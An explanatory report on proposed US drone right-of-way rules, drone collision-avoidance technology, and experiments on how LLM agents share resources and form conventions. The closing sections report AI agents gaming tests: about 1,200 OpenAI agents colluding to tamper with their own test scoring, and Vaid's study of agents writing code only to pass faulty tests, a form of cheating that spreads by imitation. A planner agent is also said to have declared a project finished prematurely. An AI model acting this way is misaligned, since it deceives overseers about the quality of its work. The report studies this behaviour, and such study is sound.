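In the United States, eCFR's *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules* currently requires every small drone to yield to all other aircraft. The operator must also normally keep the drone in sight. To fly beyond that range, an operator needs a waiver and has to explain how the drone will avoid other aircraft. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reports more than 1,000 such waivers by December 2025.

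In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules to make drone flights beyond the operator's sight routine. The rules would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds, flying mostly below 400 feet, and would reverse the right of way in much of that airspace.

### Who would yield under Part 108

The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains that a drone would have "presumptive right-of-way" over a piloted aircraft, with four exceptions. The drone would have to yield if the other aircraft was broadcasting its position, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, in Class B or C airspace (controlled airspace around busy airports), or over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind.

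| Piloted aircraft | Who yields now | Who would yield under Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting its position | Drone | Drone |
| Silent, taking off or landing | Drone | Drone |
| Silent, in Class B or C airspace or over a Category 5 area | Drone | Drone |
| Silent, anywhere else | Drone | Pilot |

The fifth case is "shielded areas" close to structures, where drones would apparently have priority even over aircraft that are broadcasting, according to the American pilots' association's formal response to the proposal (AOPA, 2025).

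AOPA also found that the proposal's rules for pilots and for drones do not match. Under the rules for pilots, drones have no priority over any aircraft in Class B or C airspace, but the rules for drones require them to yield only to aircraft that are broadcasting, taking off or landing. Read literally, the proposal means that if a drone met a helicopter that was not broadcasting while both were crossing Class B airspace, neither would have to give way. The FAA evidently means the drone to yield, but both sets of rules need to agree on which aircraft gives way.

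### The argument for the change

An ADS-B receiver is light and effective at detecting aircraft that broadcast their position. One drone operator told GAO that its drones detect these aircraft from a few miles away. A helicopter flying at 120 knots takes 90 seconds to cover 3 nautical miles, while a drone descending at 10 feet a second drops 200 feet in 20 seconds. The helicopter's pilot would probably not see the drone until much later, if at all, so it makes sense for the drone to give way.

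A drone with only an ADS-B receiver cannot detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position, so it cannot carry out its operator's duty to yield to them. Part 108 would move that duty to the pilots of those aircraft, who could return it to the drone operator by carrying a transmitter. Ambrose reports in *Rulemaking Watch*, an account of the public comments, that many drone operators support this change because it would reduce their need for expensive sensors.

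The FAA rejected the alternative of requiring every piloted aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast, citing "the additional cost and burden", according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. The agency plans to set requirements for a cheap portable transmitter that pilots could use solely to keep their right of way. The proposal therefore works partly by giving pilots an incentive to transmit instead of requiring them to.

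The change in priority gives pilots less incentive to transmit than it appears to. Transmitting makes a pilot safer because drones can detect the aircraft, and this would be equally true if drones had to yield to everyone. The change adds a legal reason to buy the device, but its main practical effect is that drone operators no longer have to detect aircraft that don't transmit.

### The argument against it

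The FAA counted about 3,100 comments, more than half of which discussed right of way. AOPA reported over a million submissions and Ambrose gives 1.9 million, so the FAA may have combined or left out many of them.

The main objection is that pilots cannot yield to drones they cannot see. AOPA cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled pilots flying near airports at 60 to 160 knots. Their chance of seeing a small drone was far below 50 per cent in every case, and well under 10 per cent for drones like those hobbyists fly.

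A drone one metre across looks as large at a tenth of a nautical mile as a light aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan does at one nautical mile, which is roughly the distance at which pilots in the Lincoln Laboratory trials spotted other aircraft. If only apparent size mattered, a helicopter pilot flying at 100 knots would first see the drone less than four seconds before reaching it, but would need 12.5 seconds to react.

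The change would also abandon the existing principle that the more manoeuvrable aircraft gives way. Many drones can stop and hover, yet a balloon that is not broadcasting its position would have to yield to them over most of the countryside. Balloonists and paraglider pilots told the FAA that they often cannot carry ADS-B equipment and could not dodge a drone at short notice even if they knew where it was. AOPA says at least 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system, so they cannot run a standard ADS-B transmitter.

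The FAA and AOPA disagree about how much piloted traffic there is at these heights. The FAA reasons that low-flying aircraft near airports are most concentrated in Class B and C airspace, so it would require drones to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting only there and over Category 5 areas. AOPA replies that crop sprayers, seaplanes, and emergency and inspection aircraft do much of their low flying in other airspace, where most aircraft don't have to broadcast. A requirement limited to busy airports would therefore apply where aircraft that aren't broadcasting are rarest.

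Using population density to decide right of way has a similar problem. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that the number of people on the ground affects how much harm a falling drone could do, but is a poor guide to how likely it is to hit another aircraft. A farming district may have few residents and many crop-spraying aircraft. Pilots also can't easily tell when they cross from one population category to another, which may change who has the right of way.

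### When a transmitter fails

Whether an aircraft is broadcasting makes a poor tie-break, because the pilot and the drone can reach opposite conclusions about it.

If a helicopter's transmitter stops working without the pilot noticing, the pilot still expects any drone to yield. The drone receives no signal, so its software treats the airspace as empty. Even if another sensor detected the helicopter, the rule would give the drone priority. Both aircraft therefore continue. A hill between them could have the same effect, since terrain blocks ADS-B signals.

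The portable devices may be especially prone to this. US government tests in 2024 found that a transmitter's position in the cockpit, the direction it pointed and the aircraft's structure all weakened the signal, and that these losses could multiply. For example, if two obstructions each let half the signal through, only a quarter gets out.

AOPA also noted that the proposal does not expressly require drones to carry a receiver, even though the planned devices would transmit directly to other aircraft and not to ground stations. A drone that relied on traffic data relayed from the ground could therefore miss an aircraft whose pilot had bought the device to make it detectable.

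When the FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026, it asked whether the devices should warn pilots of a fault. Most respondents said yes. The Air Line Pilots Association agreed but warned that more alerts could distract pilots, and that trust in the device could make them look outside less.

### Who should pay to be detected

The pilots' objection is convincing, but it also applies to the current rule. If an aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position meets a drone that has only an ADS-B receiver, neither can reliably detect the other, so no right-of-way rule can prevent a collision unless someone adds a transmitter or a sensor.

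As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 piloted aircraft a drone meets are silent. A camera that detects 70 per cent of silent aircraft would leave 30 undetected, and so would persuading 70 per cent of the silent pilots to transmit. Because either measure alone gives the same result, the argument is largely about money. Using both would leave only 9 undetected.

AOPA thinks drone operators should pay because they are the newcomers and pilots have already had to buy a lot of expensive equipment. Drone companies answer that extra sensors add weight, which makes a drone more dangerous if it hits something, but they disagree about what to require. Amazon wants every Part 108 drone to be able to detect silent aircraft, partly because the same equipment helps with birds and kites. Wing opposes such a requirement, arguing that the added weight and complexity would not always bring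 a matching safety benefit.

The industry's trade groups are also divided. The Small UAV Coalition would let piloted aircraft below 500 feet keep priority only if they broadcast their position. The Commercial Drone Alliance would require all of them to broadcast and have drones yield to those that do. NBAA, which represents business aviation, argues that if every aircraft shared its position, drones could avoid them all and the right-of-way rules would not need to change. This is the simplest solution in theory, but it requires equipping every aircraft, which the FAA rejected as too costly, and transmitters would still sometimes fail.

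In 2022, an advisory committee recommended requiring aircraft to yield if they do not broadcast their position. The FAA told GAO that this recommendation did not account for low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and military aircraft that may switch it off. The 2025 proposal added exceptions but kept the basic requirement.

The law gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue a final rule. On 3 December, the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since July, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

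### Why drones don't broadcast too

If drones broadcast their positions over ADS-B, suitably equipped pilots could see them on a display, but the FAA generally forbids drones from doing so. An ADS-B transmitter sends at least one message a second, so a thousand drones over a city would add at least a thousand messages a second to frequencies that airliners also use. The FAA expects more than a million commercial drones by 2029, and officials told GAO that drones could saturate the frequencies and degrade the system for piloted aircraft.

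This is a sound reason for the ban, but the ban leaves pilots unable to detect drones electronically, while drones detect only some piloted aircraft. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that summarised the comments, calls this a "one-way visibility gap".

Drones already broadcast their positions by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth through a system called Remote ID, which the FAA intended mainly to help police trace operators. The signal's range varies greatly. A researcher told GAO that one approved beacon's signal might reach far enough for a pilot to avoid the drone, while another's reached only a fraction of that distance.

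The FAA's long-term plan is for all aircraft to exchange positions electronically, with the first parts of the system working by about 2035. GAO found that the agency had neither decided who would do what nor set technical milestones for communication between drones and piloted aircraft. It recommended that the FAA do both, and the Department of Transportation agreed. For now, drones have to detect other aircraft without two-way communication.

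### Detecting a silent aircraft

Detect and avoid means sensors and software that let a drone detect other aircraft and keep clear of them. Most American operators with waivers rely on ADS-B receivers. In some cases, staff watch the traffic on a screen and redirect the drones, while in others software steers the drones away automatically.

A silent aircraft calls for a different kind of sensor. GAO describes three:

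| Sensor | How it finds an aircraft | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Software looks for aircraft in the image, in some systems all the way round the drone | Cloud and darkness; may confuse birds with aircraft |
| Microphones | Software compares sounds with a library of engine and propeller noise | Wind and road traffic; works best in quiet, remote places |
| Ground radar | A radio pulse bounces off the aircraft | Short range; hard to move to a new area |

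The FAA has approved each of these for at least one operator. One company combines microphones with an ADS-B receiver, and its drones avoid whatever either one detects. A second type of sensor also protects against faults in the first. For instance, jamming satellite navigation makes ADS-B positions unreliable, but a camera still works.

The range a drone's sensor needs is the closing speed multiplied by the time the drone takes to react and move. If the drone needs 5 seconds to confirm a detection and 20 to descend, its sensor must pick up a 120-knot helicopter at least 0.83 nautical miles away. Half that distance is enough at 60 knots, so a sensor that protects well against a slow ultralight may be inadequate against a fast helicopter.

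### ACAS Xu and ACAS sXu

Once a drone detects another aircraft, it has to choose a manoeuvre. The ACAS X collision-avoidance software has one version for larger drones, ACAS Xu, and another for drones under 55 pounds, ACAS sXu. Both choose manoeuvres from a precomputed table, as ACAS Xa does for airliners.

The most important difference from TCAS is that ACAS Xu can direct a drone to turn as well as to climb or descend. This helps drones that lack the power for the climbs TCAS requires. A drone that climbs at 500 feet a minute gains 250 feet in 30 seconds. If it instead turns at 3 degrees a second while flying at 100 knots, it ends up about half a nautical mile to the side of its original track in the same time.

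Turning also makes it easier for a drone to avoid an airliner that has TCAS, because the drone's turn and the airliner's climb don't cancel each other out. If both aircraft move vertically, they need to coordinate, which ACAS X versions can do much as two TCAS computers do.

Engineers have simulated encounters in which a drone with ACAS Xu changes its vertical speed towards the piloted aircraft's path late in the encounter. This is particularly dangerous because the piloted aircraft's computer has already selected a manoeuvre based on the drone's earlier apparent path. Piloted aircraft with ACAS Xa were safer than those with TCAS, and coordinating the vertical directions of the two aircraft reduced the risk further.

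Coordination helps a small delivery drone much less. Small drones generally carry no transponder for TCAS to detect, and they fly too low for TCAS to issue resolution advisories. Many helicopters and light aircraft at those heights don't have TCAS. The drone therefore has to resolve the encounter alone, and its software should allow for a pilot who does nothing or turns unexpectedly.

Automated aircraft have an advantage over piloted ones because an autopilot can carry out an advisory at once, whereas pilots often respond to TCAS late or too weakly. The advantage shrinks if a remote operator has to approve the manoeuvre first, or if the radio link to the drone is slow.

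Two small drones that meet also need a way to choose compatible manoeuvres. In 2023, the FAA sought comments on using ACAS sXu with some form of communication between drones, and asked which method the drones should use. Several methods might work, but all the drones would have to use the same one.

### What the flight tests covered

Flight tests of ACAS Xu date back to at least late 2014, when NASA took part in a series at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Marston's *ACAS-Xu Initial Self-Separation Flight Tests* documents that series. Northrop Grumman later led tests at Mojave with the laboratories that had written the software, according to AviationPros' *FAA, Industry and Academia Partner on Flight Tests of Sense-and-Avoid Avionics System*.

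The small-drone version first flew in 2018 at Griffiss Airport in New York State. Unmanned Systems Technology's *UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully Tested* (2018) reports that it could detect and avoid piloted aircraft and other drones. In 2021, the manufacturer Sagetech put a related version for air taxis on a very small device. Aviation Today's *Sagetech Demonstrates Successful Test DAA System Using ACAS Algorithms* (2021) describes its first tests, which used two piloted light aircraft, with one pilot following the computer's guidance.

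These tests are good evidence that the software can run on small equipment and guide a real aircraft, but poor evidence of how much it reduces the risk of collision. A system that failed in nearly 3 per cent of encounters would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 staged encounters without a failure. Engineers therefore need large simulations, whose results are reliable only if they model pilots' behaviour accurately. In February 2026, GAO reported that work to adapt the technology to drones flying out of sight was still at an early stage.

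### Collisions and near-collisions

In September 2017, a hobby drone hit a US Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island, New York. The drone's operator was about 2.5 miles away and could see neither aircraft. The helicopter landed safely with a damaged rotor blade. In January 2025, another hobby drone made a hole in the wing of a firefighting aeroplane over Los Angeles after the drone's operator lost sight of it. The aeroplane also landed safely.

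Both operators were breaking the rules, so the collisions provide little evidence of how well approved companies' equipment works. They do show what can happen when a drone must yield but nobody controlling it can see the other aircraft.

Near-collisions are harder to count. AOPA knows of "numerous instances" in which drones came within feet of piloted aircraft, usually without the pilot seeing them until the last moment, but gives no total. An older GAO report, summarised in AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans*, counted more than 6,000 reported drone sightings since 2014, many of them near aircraft or airports. In most cases, the FAA could not confirm that a small drone was involved. Some were probably birds or balloons, but pilots miss most small drones, so some close passes must have gone unreported.

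Better sensors do not eliminate the risk. The two Amazon drones that struck the same construction crane in Arizona had a detection system the company had advertised as "best-in-class". AOPA reports that the company found no fault with the drones or their technology and introduced extra checks for moving obstacles such as cranes. If the drones were working as designed, their design did not account for a crane that had moved into the route.

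### AI air traffic controllers

Automation may also take over some of air traffic controllers' work. In Project Bluebird, the UK's air traffic operator NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter are developing AI agents that issue instructions to aircraft in a simulator. In 2026, the researchers tested agents on exercises from the regulated course that trainee controllers must pass, and human instructors judged the results.

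Assessment by an instructor is a better test than counting losses of separation, because an instructor can also mark down a controller who keeps aircraft apart but gives needless instructions or leaves the next sector with an awkward problem. Using the same exercises for people and programs makes it harder for researchers to choose a task that happens to suit their software.

Even so, passing the test given to human trainees would not show that an AI controller was ready for live traffic. Trainees who pass still have to train under supervision with real aircraft before they can work alone. The collisions at Überlingen and Washington both involved missed or blocked radio messages, and a controller who did not know what the crews were about to do. An AI controller would have to cope with those problems as well as calculate paths that keep aircraft apart.

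### Driverless taxis at dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark junctions and blocked the road. California drivers must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop. Waymo said its cars followed this rule and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. The company blamed the blockages on a surge in these requests, which staff could not answer quickly enough. If, for example, staff could answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrived, 150 cars would be waiting after 15 minutes, and the last would wait more than seven minutes for a reply. The cars had a workable convention for each junction, but the extra check made them depend on a central team whose workload jumped when many signals failed at once. Waymo said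 it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

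## Experiments on AI agents that share resources and form conventions

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions. When several such agents share files, computing power or anything else in limited supply, they need a way to settle which of them goes first, as pilots do. Most controlled experiments on this problem use only 3 to 16 agents at a time.

### Five agents and five forks

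One test uses a puzzle that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in the 1960s. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, the result is a deadlock, in which every agent waits for another and none can proceed. Three converging aircraft face the same problem if each must give way to another.

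*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, February 2026) put five copies of the same language model round the table. At each step, an agent could pick up the left fork, pick up the right fork, put down whatever it held, or wait. If two agents reached for the same fork, the one with the lower seat number got it. An agent with both forks ate and then released them. The agents could not communicate, and each run lasted up to 30 steps. For comparison, *DPBench* also tested agents that chose their actions at random.

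| Model | Runs of each kind | Deadlocks when all act at once | Deadlocks when acting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 30 | 13% | 0% |

These rates are rough because there were so few runs. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of 11 to 47 per cent, so it may be no better or worse than random choice. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, may behave differently.

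Random agents deadlocked least because they rarely all did the same thing and sometimes put down a fork for no reason. But they wasted many moves. When all agents acted at once, the random agents ate a total of 0.30 meals per step, while GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok each managed about 0.45 despite deadlocking more often.

Acting in turn helps because each agent can see what the previous one did. This failed with Claude and Grok because they waited too much. In Claude's deadlocked runs, 36 per cent of actions were waits, and agents kept reaching for forks that others held while nobody put one down. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count such standoffs as deadlocks if they last until time runs out. They also say that a run is a deadlock if time runs out before every agent has eaten a target number of meals, but they cannot have applied this rule strictly, because five random agents acting in turn ate a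 combined average of about 1.4 meals per run and none of those runs was counted as a deadlock.

### What stopped the deadlocks

The researchers then tried to help Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, with all agents still acting at once.

| Change | Runs | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Agents remember the last five steps | 20 | 90% | 0.27 |
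| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
| Instruction to predict what neighbours will do | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait sometimes before picking up a fork | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| Fixed order for picking up forks | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents and ten forks | 30 | 10% | 1.11 |

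Under the fixed order, agents with even seat numbers pick up their right fork first, and agents with odd seat numbers pick up their left fork first. Agents 0 and 1 both reach first for the fork between them, so one of them has to wait without a fork. That agent leaves the fork on its other side free for the next neighbour, so the agents can never all be holding one fork while waiting for another. The seat number gives neighbours different roles, as the transponder address does in TCAS.

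With five agents, this rule produced more meals than any other remedy, and the same number in every run. But it distributed them least evenly, with a fairness score of 0.41 (1 means equal shares), compared with 0.69 for three rounds of messages. This is probably because contested forks always went to the agent with the lower seat number, so the same agents kept losing.

One round of messages barely helped because all five agents announced their plans at the same time and none could respond before acting. Further rounds let some of them change their plans. Agents did what they had said they would do only 76 per cent of the time, but that was enough for the extra rounds to help. The drawback is that three rounds required four to five times as many calls to the model, while the fixed order took one paragraph of instructions.

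The larger group did better because a full circle requires every agent to make the same choice. If each agent independently starts with its left fork 90 per cent of the time, all five do so in 59 per cent of cases, but all ten do so in only 35 per cent. Hasan and BusiReddyGari added a fork with every agent, so each agent still had two neighbours and the same amount to share. The result therefore doesn't mean that crowding helps, since adding aircraft to a fixed piece of airspace leaves less space for each one.

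Hasan and BusiReddyGari go too far in concluding that the rules around the agents, not the model's ability, determine whether they deadlock. Under identical rules, deadlock rates ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across models, and the researchers tested only Gemini with the messages and instructions that worked. But for Gemini, one paragraph of instructions made a bigger difference than switching to the best of the other models would have.

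### Three or four agents and a limited supply

A resource such as electricity or computing power can often serve several users at once, but not all of them. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) describes 43 runs of an experiment on this problem from February 2026, each with three or four AI agents and 30 to 100 rounds. In every round, each agent decided whether to ask for one unit of the resource. If the requests exceeded the capacity, the system overloaded. An agent scored a point if it asked and there was no overload, or if it didn't ask and there was one. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents could see how many had asked in recent rounds, but they couldn't communicate.

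As a benchmark, Mori and Johnson use agents that choose at random, with odds set so that average demand equals capacity. With three agents and one unit, each asks with probability 1/3:

- Nobody asks: (2/3)³ = 8/27
- Exactly one asks: 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27
- Overload, when two or three ask: 1 − 20/27 = 7/27, or 25.9 per cent

With four agents and two units, each agent asks for a unit with probability 1/2. The chance that exactly three ask is 4/16 and the chance that all four ask is 1/16, so the system overloads 5/16 of the time, or 31.25 per cent. In the three-agent case, the same probability would be the wrong choice because it would overload the system half the time.

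These standards are modest, because agents that took turns would never overload the system or leave a unit unused. But taking turns requires a way to decide who goes first, and these agents did not know one another's identities.

With four agents and two units, larger models (GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude Sonnet) overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku) in 53.8 per cent. Mori and Johnson attribute this to similar reasoning. If few agents asked for a unit in the last two rounds, every agent predicts low demand and asks for one, so the system overloads. Every agent then predicts high demand and stays out, which leaves both units unused.

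The effect has a simple formula. If N agents each ask with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, then:

variance of total requests = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For four agents that each ask with probability p = 1/2, the variance in the number that ask is 1 if they choose independently and 4 if they always choose alike. When they always choose alike, all four ask in half the rounds and none ask in the other half, leaving the resource unused. Overloads rise from 31.25 to 50 per cent of rounds.

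But similar reasoning can't fully explain why 72.5 per cent of rounds were overloads. If the larger models had asked half the time, they would have averaged two requests per round. An overload needs at least three, so at most two-thirds of rounds could have been overloads. The larger models must also have asked more often than the benchmark agents.

The scoring gave the agents a reason to risk overloading the system. An agent should ask if at most one of the other three will, and stay out if all three will. If exactly two others ask, it loses a point whatever it does. The first two cases are equally likely when every agent asks about 65 per cent of the time, and the system then overloads in about 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models' overload rate of 53.8 per cent is close to this, so it could come from agents independently pursuing their goal, without any crowding caused by similar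 thinking, but the larger models still did worse.

Other runs also point to excessive demand. In runs with three agents and one unit of the resource, Mori and Johnson gave all the agents in each group the same temperament. Cautious agents overloaded the system in 25 per cent of rounds, contrarians in 70, trend-followers in 81 and optimists in 89. Yet the measured correlations between agents' choices were low in all four groups, although the measure misses agents that ask in every round. Caution also had a drawback, because across all the runs the agents that asked least went an average of 73.5 consecutive rounds without getting the resource.

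The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in the agents' temperaments and in how much randomness the researchers added. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. If at least three of the four agents made requests in 72.5 per cent of rounds, the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. But they place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with large models in a group that averages only 21 per cent.

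### Teams of coding agents

Programmers already run much larger groups of agents on a shared codebase, the files that make up a program. Two agents may pick the same task or change the same lines. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, ran hundreds of agents on a single project.

At first, all the agents had equal status. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock allowed only one agent at a time to change the file. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or crashed while holding it, and some changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. For example, if every task requires the lock for 40 per cent of its duration, the group can never get more done than two and a half agents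 working without delays, however many join.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely but rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since that agent last read it. The discovery service for drone flight plans uses the same principle. Cursor's system became more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe tasks and left the difficult ones, since none of them was responsible for the whole project.

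The solution was more central planning. Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes several versions. In one, a single lead agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code and combined the results. Overloaded, it began to stop at random, do the work itself and declare the project finished too early. In the final version, a main planner divides the project into tasks and can hand part of it to a sub-planner, which can divide it again. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested it. Workers don't exchange messages with each other, so adding one doesn't give the others more messages to handle.

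Cursor also removed two central checks. One was an agent that combined everyone's work, which became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to go through it. The other was a requirement that the code be free of errors after every change. A single typing mistake could halt the project while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Without this requirement, the system peaked at about 1,000 sets of changes an hour, with a small, steady rate of errors that agents soon fixed. This works for software because someone can repair a mistake before release, but no one can undo a collision between aircraft.

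The agents spent about a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. This is good evidence that hundreds of agents can work on one project, but weaker evidence that planners made this possible, because Cursor changed its models and instructions along the way and Lin describes no controlled comparison.

A team without a central planner also did well. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 of Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000, and the compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

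These agents also used locks, but each task had its own. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file named after it, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the system made the second choose another. The separate locks probably explain why locking worked better here than at Cursor, where all the agents needed the same lock. Agents often changed the same code, but they could usually combine the changes themselves.

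The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. They had previously worked on separate failing tests, but the kernel was one large task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the team was no faster than one agent. Carlini then used an existing compiler for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler only for the rest, so that different agents ran into different bugs. Like sorting aircraft by direction, this reduced the number of conflicts in advance.

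Dividing access to a shared resource doesn't help when agents have incompatible goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Locks and turns can decide which copy works first, but they can't satisfy all three.

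### How agents settle on a convention

The researchers set the fixed order for picking up forks, but agents can also develop conventions themselves. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which two agents meet and each chooses a word at the same time. They gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise. Each agent remembers only its own recent meetings. If two agents match by chance, both become more likely to use that word again, which makes it more likely to match in later meetings. One word can spread through the whole group this way without anyone proposing it.

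Ashery and colleagues showed in 2025 that populations of language models can reach shared conventions like this, according to *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026). In the 2025 study, any agent could meet any other. Real agents usually deal with only a few others, so later studies have given each agent fixed neighbours.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 games with 16 agents, each connected to three neighbours. The agents, all copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose among ten letters. In some networks, only a few steps separated any two agents, while in others the agents formed clusters with few links between them. The researchers also varied how many past meetings each agent remembered.

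| | Memory of 2 meetings | Memory of 10 meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Matches at the end, short-path networks | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| Matches at the end, clustered networks | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| Meetings until the group settled, short-path networks | 419 | 615 |
| Meetings until the group settled, clustered networks | 926 | 190 |

Agents with longer memories agreed less in both kinds of network, probably because they held on to outdated evidence about which letters others were using. With long memories, the number of competing letters stopped changing soonest in clustered networks, but each cluster had fixed on its own letter. Agents that linked two clusters matched their neighbours least often, because those neighbours used different letters.

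Agents can therefore match at a high rate without all sharing the same rules. If two groups of drones had different but reliable tie-break rules, nearly all encounters within each group would go well, and the danger would be in encounters between the groups.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that interaction between LLM agents can strengthen their biases, create new ones or override existing ones, and that the effect of adding agents depends on the model. A test with a few agents may therefore not reliably predict what a thousand will do.

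Running live models in very large groups is expensive, so Passaro and colleagues simulated them. For each of four older models, they obtained the probability of choosing each of two words after every possible recent history, then simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents that chose with those probabilities. Agents in the sparsest networks took up to 12 times as long to agree as those in populations where any agent could meet any other. But for one pair of words, agents based on Llama never agreed in the fully mixed populations, while those with four fixed neighbours agreed every time, even with 100,000 agents. Agreement failed again when the researchers kept reshuffling the neighbours. Stable neighbours apparently let small areas of agreement form and grow.

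Some of these results may not be conventions. In Lewis's account, a rule is a convention only if another rule could have served as well. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a similar test for norms, which is to run the system many times and see whether different groups settle on different behaviour. In Passaro and colleagues' study, 42 combinations of model and word pair always reached agreement, and 40 of those mostly produced the same winning word whatever the network. That looks more like a preference built into the model than an arbitrary choice. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment with letters is a fairer test, because the model had no clear favourite when it chose without any history.

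### How a minority can overturn a convention

An established convention can collapse if enough agents refuse to follow it. Researchers test this by adding committed agents, which always use the same alternative word. The other agents still try to match their partners' words, so once there are enough committed agents, switching to the alternative makes a match more likely. Passaro and colleagues report that, in experiments with people, committed members must make up about 25 per cent of the group to overturn a convention. In Ashery and colleagues' populations of language models, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model.

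The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depends heavily on their position in the network. Passaro and colleagues tested networks of 10,000 simulated agents in which most agents had few connections and some had many. The median share needed was 3 per cent (about 260 agents) if the committed agents had the most connections, 16 per cent (about 1,600) if the researchers placed them at random, and 35 per cent (about 3,500) if they had the fewest. Some conventions were much harder to overturn, which raised the average for the best-connected positions to 9 per cent.

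The share of agents needed to change a convention can depend on the direction of the change. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, used a mathematical model of very large populations and experiments with small open models. For one pair of words, 3 per cent of agents could move a population based on a DeepSeek model from the first word to the second, but moving it back took more than 63 per cent.

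An attacker can exploit this difference by going through a third word. Suppose that moving a group directly from A to B takes 40 per cent of the agents, while moving it from A to C takes 10 per cent and from C to B takes 15 per cent. If the same agents carry out both stages, the attacker needs only 15 per cent. Flint and colleagues found routes of this kind, including some to words that no minority could have established directly, but fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate word needed less commitment in total than the direct change.

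These results show that a convention can resist one alternative and still be vulnerable to another. But the agents were choosing words, could switch freely, and lost only a few points for a mistake, so the results don't directly estimate how many rogue agents it would take to overturn a rule about who gives way.

### How cheating spreads

Agents that learn from one another can also pick up behaviour their instructions forbid. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of their own tests.

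*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 controlled experiments conducted in November 2026, covering 20,111 agent sessions. The largest group working together had 256 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Cheating meant writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

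These are its results from several of the experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |

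In teams of 4 and 16, a third of agents cheated even in the first round, when they had no earlier work to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents with no examples, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 cheated without it.

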